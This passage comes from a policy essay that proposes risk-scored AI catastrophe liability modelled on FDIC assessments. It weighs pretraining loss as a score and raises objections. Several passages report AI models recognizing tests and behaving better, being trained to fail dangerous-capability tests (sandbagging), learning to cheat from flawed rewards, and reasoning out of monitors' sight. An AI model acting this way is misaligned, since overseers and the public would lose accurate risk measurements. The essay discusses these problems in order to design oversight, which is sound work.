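B's improvement lowers its share of a $100 billion bill from $63 billion to $46 billion. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent each year, that saves B an expected $170 million a year, in addition to its share of the benefit from making a catastrophe less likely.

The same sensitivity makes scoring mistakes expensive. If B is scored 4 but should have been scored 3, it overpays by about $7 billion. A legislature could limit such errors by capping the ratio between the highest and lowest scores, as the FDIC in effect does at a little over six. A cap would keep one unusual test from determining most of the bill, but it would also undercharge a firm that really is 60 times as dangerous as its rivals for its size.

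The choice of base still matters because the base is multiplied by the score, so a developer with no revenue owes nothing under a revenue base, however bad its score. A compute base avoids this problem because every developer has to use some compute. But the score must then reflect danger per unit of compute, which a tester who looks only at safeguards would miss. A firm that gets the same capability from half the compute, for example, should have a score twice as high.

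Someone other than the developers has to supply the score, and a government office is the obvious candidate. New York's AI office sits in a department that already supervises insurers, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from several firms. Either could hire companies such as Gray Swan to run some of the tests. The developers shouldn't choose or pay the tester directly, because a tester that depends on them for business has a reason to be lenient. In the same 2011 reform, the FDIC stopped using private credit ratings to set large banks' rates, as Congress required.

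### Pretraining loss as a score

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a measure that needs no panel of experts. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss. For a text of n tokens that a model hasn't seen, its loss before reinforcement learning is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e^L.

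Pachocki proposed using loss to pace AI development, not to divide liability. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities once OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is at 0.761, and an unreleased one is at 0.732.

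Loss has some advantages as a score for liability too. It summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, it doesn't top out at 100 percent as many benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before a model has done anything risky. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which training compute doesn't measure. For that reason, one commentator from the research group METR thought it much better than compute alone for pacing (Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

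Loss depends heavily on the text and the units, however. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and Anthropic's published figures are on another scale, with Fable 5.2 at 0.237. If a law used these figures unadjusted and set each score at 1/L, Anthropic's score would be more than three times OpenAI's, even though the two firms' best released models are about equally capable. Davidmanheim also points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. A common test set and a count per character would fix most of these problems, but neither firm would want to give its rivals the test text, and a firm that had trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss.

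In the December reply, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it shouldn't be the only basis for a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on the capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights this comparison. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137. A formula that assigned more liability to models with lower loss would therefore assign more to GPT-4.5 than to o3, though o3 was more capable.

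Second, a developer can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the final product. It could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly for goals other than predicting the next token. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't choose models by their loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so would predict ordinary text badly. A developer that wanted a low score on a general capability index would have to damage its product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than a deliberately worsened loss.

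Third, a limit that applied only to pretraining would probably lead developers to use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous, because a flaw in how training rewards a model can teach it to cheat. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic audited four models that had gone through the later stages of training together, and that the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. On a scale where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable was also the best of the four at recognizing that it was being tested.

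However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan admits this but replies that the monitoring models can improve too. Nobody has settled which effect is larger.

All three reasons apply to liability. A developer that paid more for a lower loss would have the same reasons to disguise its loss or shift its effort to reinforcement learning. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between developers. The relationship between loss and capability may not be stable either. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The improvement in its capability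 scores hasn't sped up nearly as much.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. A liability score could use the first three, but the measures of research speedup indicate where a company is heading more than how dangerous its current models are.

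### Objections to risk scores

Developers could train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. To make this harder, Gray Swan keeps its questions private and runs public competitions to find new attacks, which developers can't easily prepare for. In one competition that ended on November 27, about 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. A model could still recognize a test and behave better than usual. Testers could compare its behavior with logs from real use, but in the UK's experience, according to 智东西, neither asking the models nor reading their written reasoning caught all the cheating.

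Gaming is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous capabilities than for tests of general ability. A developer that makes its model look bad at general tasks loses customers, but few customers need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen. A developer could train the model to fail biology tests while leaving the knowledge in place for anyone able to extract it. Testers can check for this by retraining a copy of the model to score as high as it can, if the developer gives them enough access.

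Scores also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan's list of recent models includes three from Google dated between November 10 and 18, 2026, and their safeguards can change without a new release. Updating scores every quarter, as the FDIC does with its rates, would be too slow. A law could require a score for every major release and use whichever scores were in force on the date of the catastrophe. The testing would cost a few million dollars, which is small compared with a $7 billion error in one firm's bill.

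The hardest objection to answer is that developers control what testers see. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, almost seven points above its best released model. A score based on released models would have excluded it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but these promises are voluntary, and the companies could withdraw them when the results started to cost them money.

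The law gives bank examiners access to banks, so they don't depend on promises. A liability statute could give AI testers the same access to developers, and assign the maximum score to any developer that refused it. In the two-firm example, if A's score rose from 1 to 6 because it kept testers out, its share would rise from 37 to 78 percent. This works only on firms that courts can reach, but no other firms would pay damages anyway.
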